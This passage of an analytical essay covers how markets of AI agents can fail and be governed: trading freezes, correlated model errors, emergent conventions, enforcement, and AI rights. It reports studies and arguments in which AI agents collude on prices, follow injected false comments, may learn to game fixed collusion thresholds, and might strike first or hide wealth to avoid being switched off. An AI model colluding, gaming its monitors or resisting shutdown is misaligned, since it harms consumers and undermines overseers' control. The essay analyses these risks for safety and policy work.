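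To test whether a freeze could trap investors in a share that should fall, Wang and Saxena cut the company's true value by 8%. Without protection, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors lost more than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and loss limits, the price ended close to the new value. But the freeze also caused false alarms, stopping the DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times in a normal hour and agents based on a Gemini model 2.4 times.

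Real agents would also be less synchronised than these. When each agent followed its own schedule of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in only 13% of runs, but 600 crashed it in 97%. Varying the timing therefore raised the number of agents needed for a crash but did not prevent crashes.

These protections are not yet standard for AI. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for AI trading systems and found none that described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. American and European rules already require hard limits or kill switches for conventional trading programs, so adding the missing protections seems to require effort more than invention.

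### Stopping harm before it happens

A circuit breaker reacts to losses, so some harm has to happen before it trips, as the exposure formula shows. Mohammadi gave the purchasing company a breaker that stopped every agent once losses reached the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit with instant information and 2.2 times with information 50 ticks old, only slightly below the 2.4 times reached without a breaker.

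A shared budget worked better. Before placing an order, an agent had to reserve enough of the budget to cover the likely loss, and the system refused the order if too little was left. This kept losses within the limit in every run where the estimates were right. But the system approved only 14% of the extra orders, so the company missed most of the surge. Later routine orders also had to wait until the budget was renewed.

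Delay made correction less effective here too. When the price surge also made orders harder to cancel than the system assumed, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. If the system corrected its estimates five ticks into the surge, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and after ten ticks the correction no longer helped.

A company can set a budget for its own agents, but somebody else has to protect a market that many companies share. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes several levels of response, triggered by signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. The system might first slow the fastest agents or charge them more for each transaction. In a severe case, it would pause all non-essential activity until someone worked out what went wrong.

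*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues wrote for the Australian government, also suggests a compulsory wait between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. This gives others time to respond, but in the delay model it also raises *d*, which could make the market less stable if the agents were the ones correcting prices. Limiting how much agents trade lowers *k*, which makes the market in the model more stable. A wait is more useful when agents would otherwise add to a fall, or when somebody can use the time to cancel a bad order.

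### Could AI monitors keep up?

One possible answer is to use AI to monitor AI. Tomašev and colleagues expect that people often won't be able to oversee agents in real time, so they want automated overseers to do the first round of checks. Unlike a simple rule that responds only to a falling price, an AI monitor could also read the agents' messages and might notice that they were all acting on the same false report.

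But AI monitors can be slow too. Wang and Saxena's agents made decisions every four minutes because a real AI trading system took that long. The last and steepest part of the 2010 crash lasted about 15 seconds, so a monitor that needed four minutes to decide would have missed it. It seems better to use simple rules for emergencies and let AI monitors investigate slower or subtler problems. Monitors might also make the same errors as the agents they watch, especially if they run on the same model.

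A monitor also needs the authority to act. The Chicago exchange could pause the E-mini because every trade in it went through that exchange. Reid and colleagues point out that agents on the open internet may interact without a central authority over them. A monitor there might detect a runaway process within a second but have no way to stop it.

People can remain in control even when a machine makes the immediate decision. An electrical fuse blows without anyone's approval, but people decided when it should blow, and they can inspect and replace it. Control weakens if nobody understands the rule, or if so much depends on the system that nobody dares to change it. Critch raised a related concern about tightly coupled systems, in which trouble in one part quickly affects others. He argued that fixing them often means adding more tight connections, and that this process can itself be hard to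 stop. Each new monitor connected to every agent could tighten the coupling further.

### Losing control slowly

The flash crash was obvious while it was happening because prices were visible on screens and everyone roughly agreed on what normal looked like. Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades afterwards. Some other fast failures, such as an automated military strike, would be much harder to undo, but they would still be easy to notice.

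A gradual loss of human control may not look like a failure, because no sharp fall triggers a circuit breaker and people may disagree about whether anything is wrong. In the exposure formula, the actions are slow and each does little harm, but the time until someone intervenes could be decades.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch argued that harmful agent-agnostic processes can arise however fast the agents are. The fly book is a small example, because the two pricing rules together guaranteed the spiral. Running them once a month would have delayed the $23 million price by about four years, but would not have prevented it unless someone had used that time to check the prices.

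Speed still matters to the slow process because firms lose business while they wait for people, as the haulier lost loads while a person approved its contracts. A compulsory waiting period could remove much of this disadvantage. If every haulier's bid took effect only after an hour, a firm whose staff spent that hour checking bids would be no slower than one that skipped the checks. The firm would still have to pay its staff, who might approve every bid without reading it. Hauliers might also move their business to a country without the waiting period, much as companies do in one version of Critch's Production Web.

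## Do many agents built on a few models behave like many independent ones?

A compulsory wait helps other agents catch a bad decision only if they don't make the same mistake. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If one shopping agent overvalues a used car by €500 and another undervalues it by €500, their average is right. Two agents that run on the same model may both overvalue it by €500, and averaging their estimates then leaves the error unchanged.

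Correlation measures how far errors move together. At 0, one agent's error reveals nothing about another's, and at 1 they always err together. Suppose *N* agents are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is *r*. Their average estimate is then as reliable as the average of this many independent agents:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

To see why, let *σ*² be the variance of one agent's error, which is roughly its typical size squared. Squaring the sum of all the errors gives *N* terms worth *σ*² each, one per agent, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms worth *rσ*² each, one for every ordered pair of agents. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

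*σ*² (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*

The average of *n* independent agents has a variance of *σ*²/*n*, and setting the two equal gives the formula.

| Number of agents | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 3.3 |

If each of the 10,000 agents is typically wrong by €500, their average is typically wrong by €5 when the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0, by €50 when it is 0.01 and by €274 when it is 0.3. The effective number of independent agents cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many agents join.

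This matters for Hayek's account of stability, in which one producer steps in when another fails. Suppose AI agents order the flour for a city's 1,000 bakeries, and each agent fails one day in 100. If the failures are independent, about ten bakeries have no bread on a typical day, and their customers walk to another one. If every bakery then switches to the same, more reliable model, which fails one day in 200 but fails everywhere at once, the average number of failures falls from ten a day to five, but about twice a year the whole city has no bread. Each baker was right to choose the more reliable model. The loss of backup is an externality, so no baker has much reason to prevent it.

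### How similar are the models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They would have agreed a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Part of this agreement may be because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would affect people too. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models.

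Other studies have estimated the effective number directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer given by most of 100 people counted as correct. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses to a prompt. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model in a forecasting market did no better than a single copy working alone.

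| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two sets of instructions | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Ten forecasters running on one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |

Using models from different companies helped surprisingly little. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People also share errors, but less. Kohli roughly estimates that ten human answers were worth four to six independent ones.

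A panel that is worth few independent judges can still be accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven models, including five small open ones, was worth 3.8 independent judges but was right slightly less often. For routine work, a few accurate and similar models may be the best choice.

Rare joint failures are a bigger concern, and the average correlation can understate them. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models had an average correlation of 0.46, but all of them were wrong on 16 of 480 questions. A standard model of correlated risk would need a correlation of 0.88 to produce that many joint failures. The size of this gap is uncertain because it is based on only 16 questions. Still, a market may be much less diverse on its worst days than it usually appears.

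### Similarity when there is no right answer

Many decisions, such as what to call a product or where to meet, have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models 50 times. They used software that turns text into numbers to measure how close the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. When the answers came from the same model, their average similarity was above 80% for 79% of the requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

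*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the study's comparison was too easy, because Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of such pairs still scored above 80%. The original answers passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. But nobody had asked people for metaphors under the same conditions, and many people might also describe time as a river.

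Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, provide a human comparison for simpler choices. They asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. Some had no reason to match anyone, some had to give the same answer as an unseen partner, and some had to give a different one. Partners couldn't communicate. This is how often two answers matched:

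| Task | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name anything valid | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models were much better than people at matching each other's choices and worse at choosing differently. Similarity therefore helps when agents need a common file format or meeting place, but does harm when every patient's agent asks for the nine o'clock appointment. Models that reasoned before answering did better at choosing differently, so this weakness may shrink.

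### Biases that appear only in a group

Models can also become more alike by interacting. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, later published in *Science Advances*). In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five games, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group.

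With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter by round 15. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. The agents solved a coordination problem without a leader, which is a small-scale example of benign emergence.

But some letters won more often than others, even among models that showed no preference on their first move. Ashery and colleagues ran a version with two letters to find out why. Agents nearly always kept a letter that had just matched and dropped one that hadn't. The bias appeared by the third game, after mixed results. With the letters M and Q, one history of two failures led agents to choose M 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, agents chose Q only 45% of the time. M therefore matched slightly more often, so more agents used it, until it took over.

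A developer who tested a new agent's first choice would have found no bias. Testing the agent with many histories could have revealed it, but a real market has far too many possible histories to try. Baronchelli argues that agents that trade with each other could settle on standard terms in the same way, so that people authorise each bargain but nobody chooses the standard terms.

A group can also abandon an established convention. When Ashery and colleagues added enough agents that always used the losing letter, the whole group switched to it. People could use this method to replace a harmful convention, but an attacker could also use it to replace a good one.

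### Why shared failure can look like success

In *Scaling Sameness*, the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute explains that agents with a shared blind spot can all reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, without any of them reporting a problem. To a person watching the output, this looks the same as several careful reviewers confirming a correct answer, and people often trust an answer more when reviewers agree on it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this failure "monoculture collapse" and distinguish it from conformity bias, in which agents talk each other into an error.

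Agreement among models can be misleading. In Kohli's results, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 questions, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. An overseer who assumed the models' errors were independent would have expected it to be wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Gradient Institute suggests treating unanimity on an unfamiliar or ambiguous question as a possible warning sign. This is reasonable for high-stakes decisions but would be a poor general rule, because unanimous answers in Kohli's test were still right much more often than split ones. An easier check is to mix in cases with known answers, which Hossain and colleagues recommend for finding shared mistakes. Gradient Institute also recommends using reviewers that work in different ways, such as people and fixed rules. For example, a rule that blocks any flour order above ten tonnes has different blind spots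 from a language model.

### When similarity makes a market safer

Agents that react alike can stabilise a market if they are right about the value of what they trade. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated trading in a share whose true value they controlled. Each market combined copies of one AI model with traders who bought and sold at random. As AI agents replaced the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely.

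Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments a round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap between the price and the true value was five to seven times the baseline. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 pushed the price in the wrong direction more often than the right one. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested whether they would follow bad instructions. But it shows how the agents' similarity can help or harm, depending on the information they all receive.

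Similar agents should also be easier to oversee. A regulator can test three models far more thoroughly than 3,000, and a developer can fix a fault in every copy of a model with one update. If the few leading models all refuse to help with fraud, a criminal can't simply try the next one. But a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others, and an update helps only after somebody has noticed the fault.

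In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend the use of similar hiring algorithms across employers. Critics fear that one shared algorithm could shut the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one, and that when the best candidate takes the first job, the runner-up can take the second. They add that discrimination is easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

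This answer works well for jobs but less well for interviews. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but a good applicant whom the models misjudged would have had few other chances to show an employer their ability.

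Hedden and Raghavan accept a different objection, that several algorithms together hold more information than one does. A single algorithm that combined them all could use that information at least as well, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining them is practical.

### What this means for Drexler's hope

Drexler expected AI systems with different histories and opposed goals to find it hard to collude. Correlated errors don't refute this, because systems can make the same mistakes without sharing goals. Two accountants who learned from the same textbook may both miss a fraud without either helping to hide it. However, Drexler also relied on competing systems to find faults in each other's work, and shared errors make them less able to do that.

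Ballestero and colleagues' results give more reason to worry about collusion itself. When the goal was to match each other's choices, two different models did so 53% of the time without communicating, compared with 31% for people. Sellers' agents might use the same ability to settle on a high price. But cooperation is harder to sustain in a cartel than in a matching game, because each member can gain by undercutting the rest. In Lee's pricing experiment, mixing models from different companies made some markets competitive but left profits in others close to monopoly levels.

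Drexler's advice to use varied systems therefore still seems sound, but following it requires measuring how often the systems fail together, not just buying from several companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting suppliers or model families may overstate how varied a system is.

### Will there still be many decision-makers?

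AI could also reduce the number of firms that make separate decisions. Hayek thought decisions should stay with the "man on the spot" because no central office could collect what that person knew. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, argues that AI weakens this argument in two ways. It can turn local know-how into data that a head office can copy, and it lets the head office process far more of that data.

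Their model compares branches owned by their managers with branches owned by a head office. Managers who own their branches have more reason to put in effort, because they would keep some of the benefit if they left the chain. A head office can make that effort worth more by coordinating the branches. Let *N* be the number of branches, *K* the number that the head office can coordinate, *λ* how many times more valuable coordination makes a manager's extra effort, and *α* the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that a manager could get alone. If the branches are alike, central ownership is certain to produce more when

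*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

In a chain of 100 cafés with *α* at 0.2, coordination has to make effort about six times as valuable if the head office can coordinate only 20 cafés. If AI lets it coordinate all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

Their early evidence mostly concerns older technology. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to decide when its shops should mix dough and hand out free samples. Businesses with a single shop made about half of American retail sales in 1977 but only about a third in 2007, as national chains spread. This shift is consistent with the argument, but computers were only one of large chains' advantages.

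Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that favour local control. Some knowledge is hard to record, some decisions can't wait for a distant computer, and laws may require a person to decide. AI can also bring information to local businesses, so an independent café might buy and plan as skilfully as a chain. They still expect centralisation where branches gain a lot from coordination.

### Do open models keep the market varied?

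The main force in the other direction is the spread of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. In August 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that these models were still far from the norm in large companies, although many were experimenting with them. Adoption then seems to have risen quickly. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports figures from the data company Databricks showing that open models' share of business AI usage rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. The telecoms company AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims for 70% within a year, according to *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (机器之心, 2026).

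But spending is becoming more concentrated. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 400 decision-makers at American companies in September, as 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of the companies' AI spending, up from 50% a year earlier. Open models' share also grew, from 11% to 19%, so smaller suppliers of closed models seem to have lost the most share. Open models give businesses an alternative to the three leading companies, but a single family, Moonshot AI's Kimi, received 61% of the spending on them.

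Customised versions could add variety, but few developers make them. In the same survey, 10% trained a model further for their own purposes, up from 6% in 2025. It is also unclear how much independence this training creates. When Hossain and colleagues gave three small open models extra training as judges, the average correlation in a panel of six judges built from them fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. But all three had the same kind of training, and companies that train models on their own private data might end up with more varied ones.

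Combining leading models with weaker open ones made a bigger difference. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of a leading model and a small open one had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Businesses are adopting open models partly because they have become much better, and if more accurate models continue to share more of their errors, open models may add less independence as they catch up.

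A government could require essential services, such as hospitals and payment systems, to keep a backup that rarely fails at the same time as the main system. A weaker model or even a paper order form would be enough for the bakeries, as long as it worked on the two days a year when the better model failed.

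## Who can enforce contracts, property and liability among AI agents?

Bargains between AI agents, like a law requiring hospitals to keep a backup system, would achieve little unless someone could find and penalize violators. Krier therefore left enforcement of these bargains to the state. Enforcing a deal requires an identifiable party, a breach that others can observe, something that party can lose, and an authority able to act.

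Suppose a builder's agent pays €10,000 for timber that never arrives. If the seller is a local company, the builder knows its name, can show the unfilled order, and can ask a court to seize the contents of its warehouse. Let *i* be the chance that the builder identifies the seller, *b* the chance of then proving the breach, and *a* the chance that an authority then acts. If the seller gains *G* by cheating and loses *L* when enforcement succeeds, cheating doesn't pay as long as

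*i* × *b* × *a* × *L* ≥ *G*

If each chance is 90%, the seller must stand to lose about €13,700. If each is 50%, the figure rises to €80,000. If the chance of identifying the seller is only 10%, the figure is about €123,000, even when the other two chances are 90%.

AI agents can fall short on every condition:

| Condition | Ordinary company | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable party | Has a registered name and address | Can change its name, and many copies can share one |
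| Observable breach | Leaves contracts, invoices and witnesses | Can log everything, but whoever runs it may alter the logs |
| Something to lose | Owns property and a reputation | Has only what its owner or its own account holds |
| Authority able to act | Answers to courts where it operates | Can move to a computer in another country |

Most agents today have an owner who can be sued. If one of OpenAI's Dots orders timber and the payment fails, the seller can seek payment from the user whose account it used. Good logs could make the breach easier to prove than the breach of a spoken agreement between two people.

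Agents without such an owner are harder to deal with. *Sovereign Agents* (2026) describes a new class of agents that run on blockchain networks and other decentralised infrastructure. They hold their own cryptographic keys, manage digital assets, carry out transactions and can keep running without any single human authority's permission. A court trying to recover the builder's €10,000 would have no director to summon. It could order one copy deleted, but another could carry on under a new name, as the fraudster in Karten and colleagues' used-car market did.

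Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that leading language models, unlike most software, cost a significant amount to run. An agent with no owner must therefore keep getting money to buy computing power, and authorities may be able to put pressure on its supplier even if they can't reach the agent. According to the essay, though, regulation probably can't prevent such agents from appearing, and people may want more open-weight models to defend themselves with.

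### Registering agents and keeping records

Markets depend on identity systems that people rarely notice. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, trace some of them to antiquity. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its subjects so it could tax and conscript them, and Athenians had to register as citizens before they could own land or use the courts. Companies still have to register with a state before they can sue or be sued there, but nobody has yet built an equivalent system for AI agents.

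One way to hold agents accountable that Hadfield and Koh consider is for a government to require every agent to have a registered owner who answers for everything it does. But courts rarely hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an owner's instructions may be as vague as "go make $1 million". If the agent makes the money by fraud, the owner may truthfully say that nobody could have expected it. A stricter rule would hold the owner liable anyway, but it would also discourage people from using agents whose behaviour they can't predict. That may be a good thing where the harm could be large.

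The law could make an AI agent a legal person, as it does with corporations, so that the agent could sue and be sued in its own name. The agent would also need assets that a court could seize, because otherwise a victim who won the case would collect nothing. An owner could give an agent only €100 and send it to do business that could cause €1 million of harm, so lawmakers would presumably have to set a minimum amount of capital or insurance, as they already do for some businesses.

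Records of past behaviour can also deter cheating, but Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach should exclude an agent forever. They cite models in which erasing some records makes a market work better, partly because buyers stop concentrating on a few sellers with long, favourable histories. False records are more dangerous, since in one model they cite, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived participants who can manipulate their records.

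Failing to tell agents apart could have worse consequences than unpaid bills. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines produce either goods for people or more machines. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish ordinary machines from "mutants" that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over in every stable outcome and human consumption falls to zero. The result is theoretical, but it gives governments another reason to care about identifying agents.

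Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents doing specialised work might need something like the licences that doctors and lawyers need. An agent in finance might have to pass tests and trade only on approved platforms. To set such tests, regulators would need to know more about how companies train their models, and much of that information is now a trade secret.

Agents might be able to enforce some deals without a court. Hadfield and Koh note that software can base its decisions on another program's source code. For example, a program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies would cooperate even if they never met again, because changing one to make it cheat would also make the other stop cooperating. People can't make this kind of commitment because they can't read each other's minds. But each agent would have to prove that the code it showed was the code it ran. Reading a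 language model's code also reveals little, because the model consists mostly of billions of numbers whose effects nobody fully understands. If such commitments did work, sellers' agents could also use them to run a cartel.

### Would property rights give AIs a reason to keep the peace?

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) proposes, mainly to protect people, that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. They worry that an AI whose goals differ from ours, and which people may switch off at any time, has a reason to attack first, and that people who expect this have a reason to strike before it does.

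A promise to leave each other alone would not solve this. As *Beyond Control*, a summary of the proposal, explains, people could drop a costly promise as soon as they felt threatened, and a slight change in the balance of power could restart the conflict. Trade gives both sides something to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it brings each side a gain of *t* a year, and that each values next year's gain at a fraction *δ* of this year's. An attack worth *A* doesn't pay as long as

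*t* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *A*

With *t* at 1 and *δ* at 0.95, trade is worth 20, so neither side would give it up for an attack worth 15. The right to make contracts matters because an AI that can't sue for its pay has little reason to work before it is paid. The right to own property also gives courts something to seize when the AI breaks a deal.

The peace lasts only while people have something to sell. If *t* falls to 0.5, trade is worth 10, which is less than the attack is worth. Goldstein's answer relies partly on comparative advantage, the principle that even a party that is better at everything gains by buying some things from others. Say an AI can produce 1,000 reports or 100 meals in an hour, while a person can produce one of either. Making a meal takes the AI as long as writing ten reports, so it gains by buying one from the person for five. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that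 five reports will buy the person enough food and housing. And if dealing with a slow human takes the AI longer than writing five reports, it won't buy the meal at all.

Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights are not a complete solution, and they identify a case in which rights would make people less safe. A moderately powerful AI could use its property to become so powerful that it no longer feared a fight or gained from trade. One critic thought people should expect exactly this, and would therefore deny AIs property. The objection is serious because owning property is a normal way to gain power. A cap on what an AI may own could help, but somebody would have to enforce it against an AI with good reasons to hide its wealth under other names.

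Copying AIs also causes legal problems. The AXRP interview *44 – Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) covers how to tell one AI from another and whether companies could profit from AIs with rights. If one of 10,000 copies signs a contract, a court must decide whether the other 9,999 are bound by it and whether it can seize their money. And a company has little reason to spend billions training an AI that keeps everything it earns. Lawmakers could let the developer take a share, but a large share would leave the AI with little to lose.

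Some experts also fear that giving AIs rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights conflict all the time and that legal systems have ways to resolve these conflicts. It argues that an off-switch would be at least as safe and feasible if AIs had rights as if the law treated them as objects. This is plausible if officials can switch an AI off first and hold a hearing later, as happens when police arrest someone. If they needed a judge's permission beforehand, a fast AI could do a lot of damage while they waited.

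### Terms that nobody wrote

Even perfect enforcement of every contract would not cover some harms. Baronchelli borrows Thomas Hobbes's distinction between an actor, who acts for somebody else, and an author, the person represented. An agreement the actor makes with the author's permission binds the author. In the same way, a user who tells an AI agent to rent a flat is bound by the lease it signs. But the going prices and standard terms that agents settle on among themselves have no author.

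Suppose landlords' AI agents start adding a clause that makes tenants pay for repairs. Tenants' agents accept it because most available flats have it, and soon nearly all flats do. A tenant with a broken boiler then has a valid contract and a landlord who is keeping to it. A court has no breach to punish, and no single person or company made the clause standard.

Baronchelli asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach somebody with the authority to put it right. Hobbes wanted a single sovereign to settle disputes. Baronchelli thinks it is more likely that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, and that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer different institutions to hold different powers, as they do in existing markets.

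Under existing law, a legislature can void a repair clause in every lease at once, without proving that any landlord did wrong. This is only a partial answer, because the legislature has to notice the problem first, and agents might settle on a different clause with the same effect by the following week. Regulators would need data on what agents are agreeing to across the market and the power to change terms quickly.

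The law could also treat a group of agents as one party. Franklin and Rachman (2026) note in *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms* that laws usually address individuals or organisations. The philosopher Christian List argues that some collectives, such as corporations, are best understood as agents with goals of their own. This could work for a team of AI agents run by one company, because a court could hold the whole team responsible without identifying which agent made the mistake. It works less well for the repair clause, because the landlords' agents have no shared plan or bank account, and fining all of them would punish those that merely copied the market.

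### Building enforcement into the market

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes making the missing conditions requirements for joining the market. Before an agent could join, its owner would have to link it to a verified legal identity, and the same would apply to any agents it created. A tamper-resistant ledger would record what agents did. Simple contracts would pay out automatically once software confirmed the work was done. An AI judge would decide whether work that is harder to assess, such as a written report, met the terms.

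Agents would also have to deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work, and would forfeit it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. In the timber example, if the chance of successful enforcement is one in eight, a €10,000 deal would need an €80,000 bond. An honest seller gets the bond back, so a week's deposit would cost only the lost interest, about €77 at 5% a year. A seller with €80,000 could afford this, but many small businesses don't have that much to deposit. The bond must also cover only one deal at a time, since a seller that could accept 100 orders on the same bond would gain €1 million by cheating on all of them.

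Insurance could help small sellers. Under the proposal, insurers would charge more to cover risky agents and refuse to cover some, which would give developers a reason to make agents safer. The proposal would also tax harm to outsiders. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicate text would pay a higher fee because it makes the database worse for everyone else.

The registry, the judges and the bonds would themselves be worth capturing, because whoever controlled them could exclude competitors or ignore friends' offences. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that powerful people, or a group of AI agents, might capture this system and even use it as a weapon. Dividing these jobs between institutions, as Baronchelli suggests, would make capture harder, though disputes would probably take longer to settle.

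Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a research programme on this subject called Scaling Trust. Its thesis (Obadia, 2026), like Krier's essay, starts from the idea that AI is reducing transaction costs. Obadia imagines agents that represent people faithfully and can easily find help, negotiate and verify on their behalf without revealing their private information. Verification matters most for enforcement, because a builder whose agent can check the timber before releasing payment may never need a court. But it does less to protect a neighbour who is harmed by a deal without being party to it.

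How far anyone can enforce contracts, property and liability among AI agents depends on where the agents interact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. A company that runs every agent in a system can correct any of them. Companies that share a marketplace can agree on rules, but each gives up some of its power to act alone. On the open internet, nobody has authority over the whole system.

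The Australian report identifies gaps that neither single companies nor voluntary groups can close, but leaves policy recommendations to others. These gaps affect the optimistic argument because an entry requirement protects a marketplace that people want to enter but does nothing about agents that trade elsewhere. More agents will trade elsewhere if joining is expensive.

### Fines worked where a written ban did not

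One experiment, reported in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), has tested enforcement on AI agents that collude. It reused Lin and colleagues' two-product market, in which pairs of firms had divided the products between them. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three systems, using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, alone and in pairs.

In one system, the firms had no rules. In another, their instructions banned collusion. In the third, a simple program checked for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. It first issued a warning, then fined firms 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspended them. Firms could earn credits by returning to normal competition.

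| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference to collusion, and GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion with every combination of models. A fine can make collusion unprofitable. If collusion raises a round's profit from 80 to 100, a 35% fine leaves the firm with 65. But the threat of fines didn't prevent all collusion. The program issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty.

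Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. The program penalised firms for much the same things, so they may partly have learned to avoid looking like a cartel. The lower profits suggest a real change in behaviour, although the fines caused some of the drop. The researchers recognise that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends keeping thresholds secret for this reason, but secrecy would make it harder for an honest firm to know what it may do or to challenge a penalty.

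The experiment also gave the enforcer everything it needed: two known firms, complete data on what they produced, profits to fine, and a program with the power to suspend them. The result is good evidence that incentives can restrain AI agents when all four conditions hold, but it doesn't show whether anyone could create them on the open internet.

### Attackers who have no reason to bargain

AI-assisted cyberattacks meet almost none of the conditions. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Such attackers hide their identities, often work from abroad, and deposit no bond. If the chance of punishing an attacker is one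 in 100, the penalty has to exceed 100 times the gain to deter the attack.

A victim can bargain with an attacker, as companies do when they pay a ransom. But the payment rewards the attack, and no court will enforce the attacker's promise not to return. Lower transaction costs make this worse by letting an attacker negotiate with thousands of victims at once.

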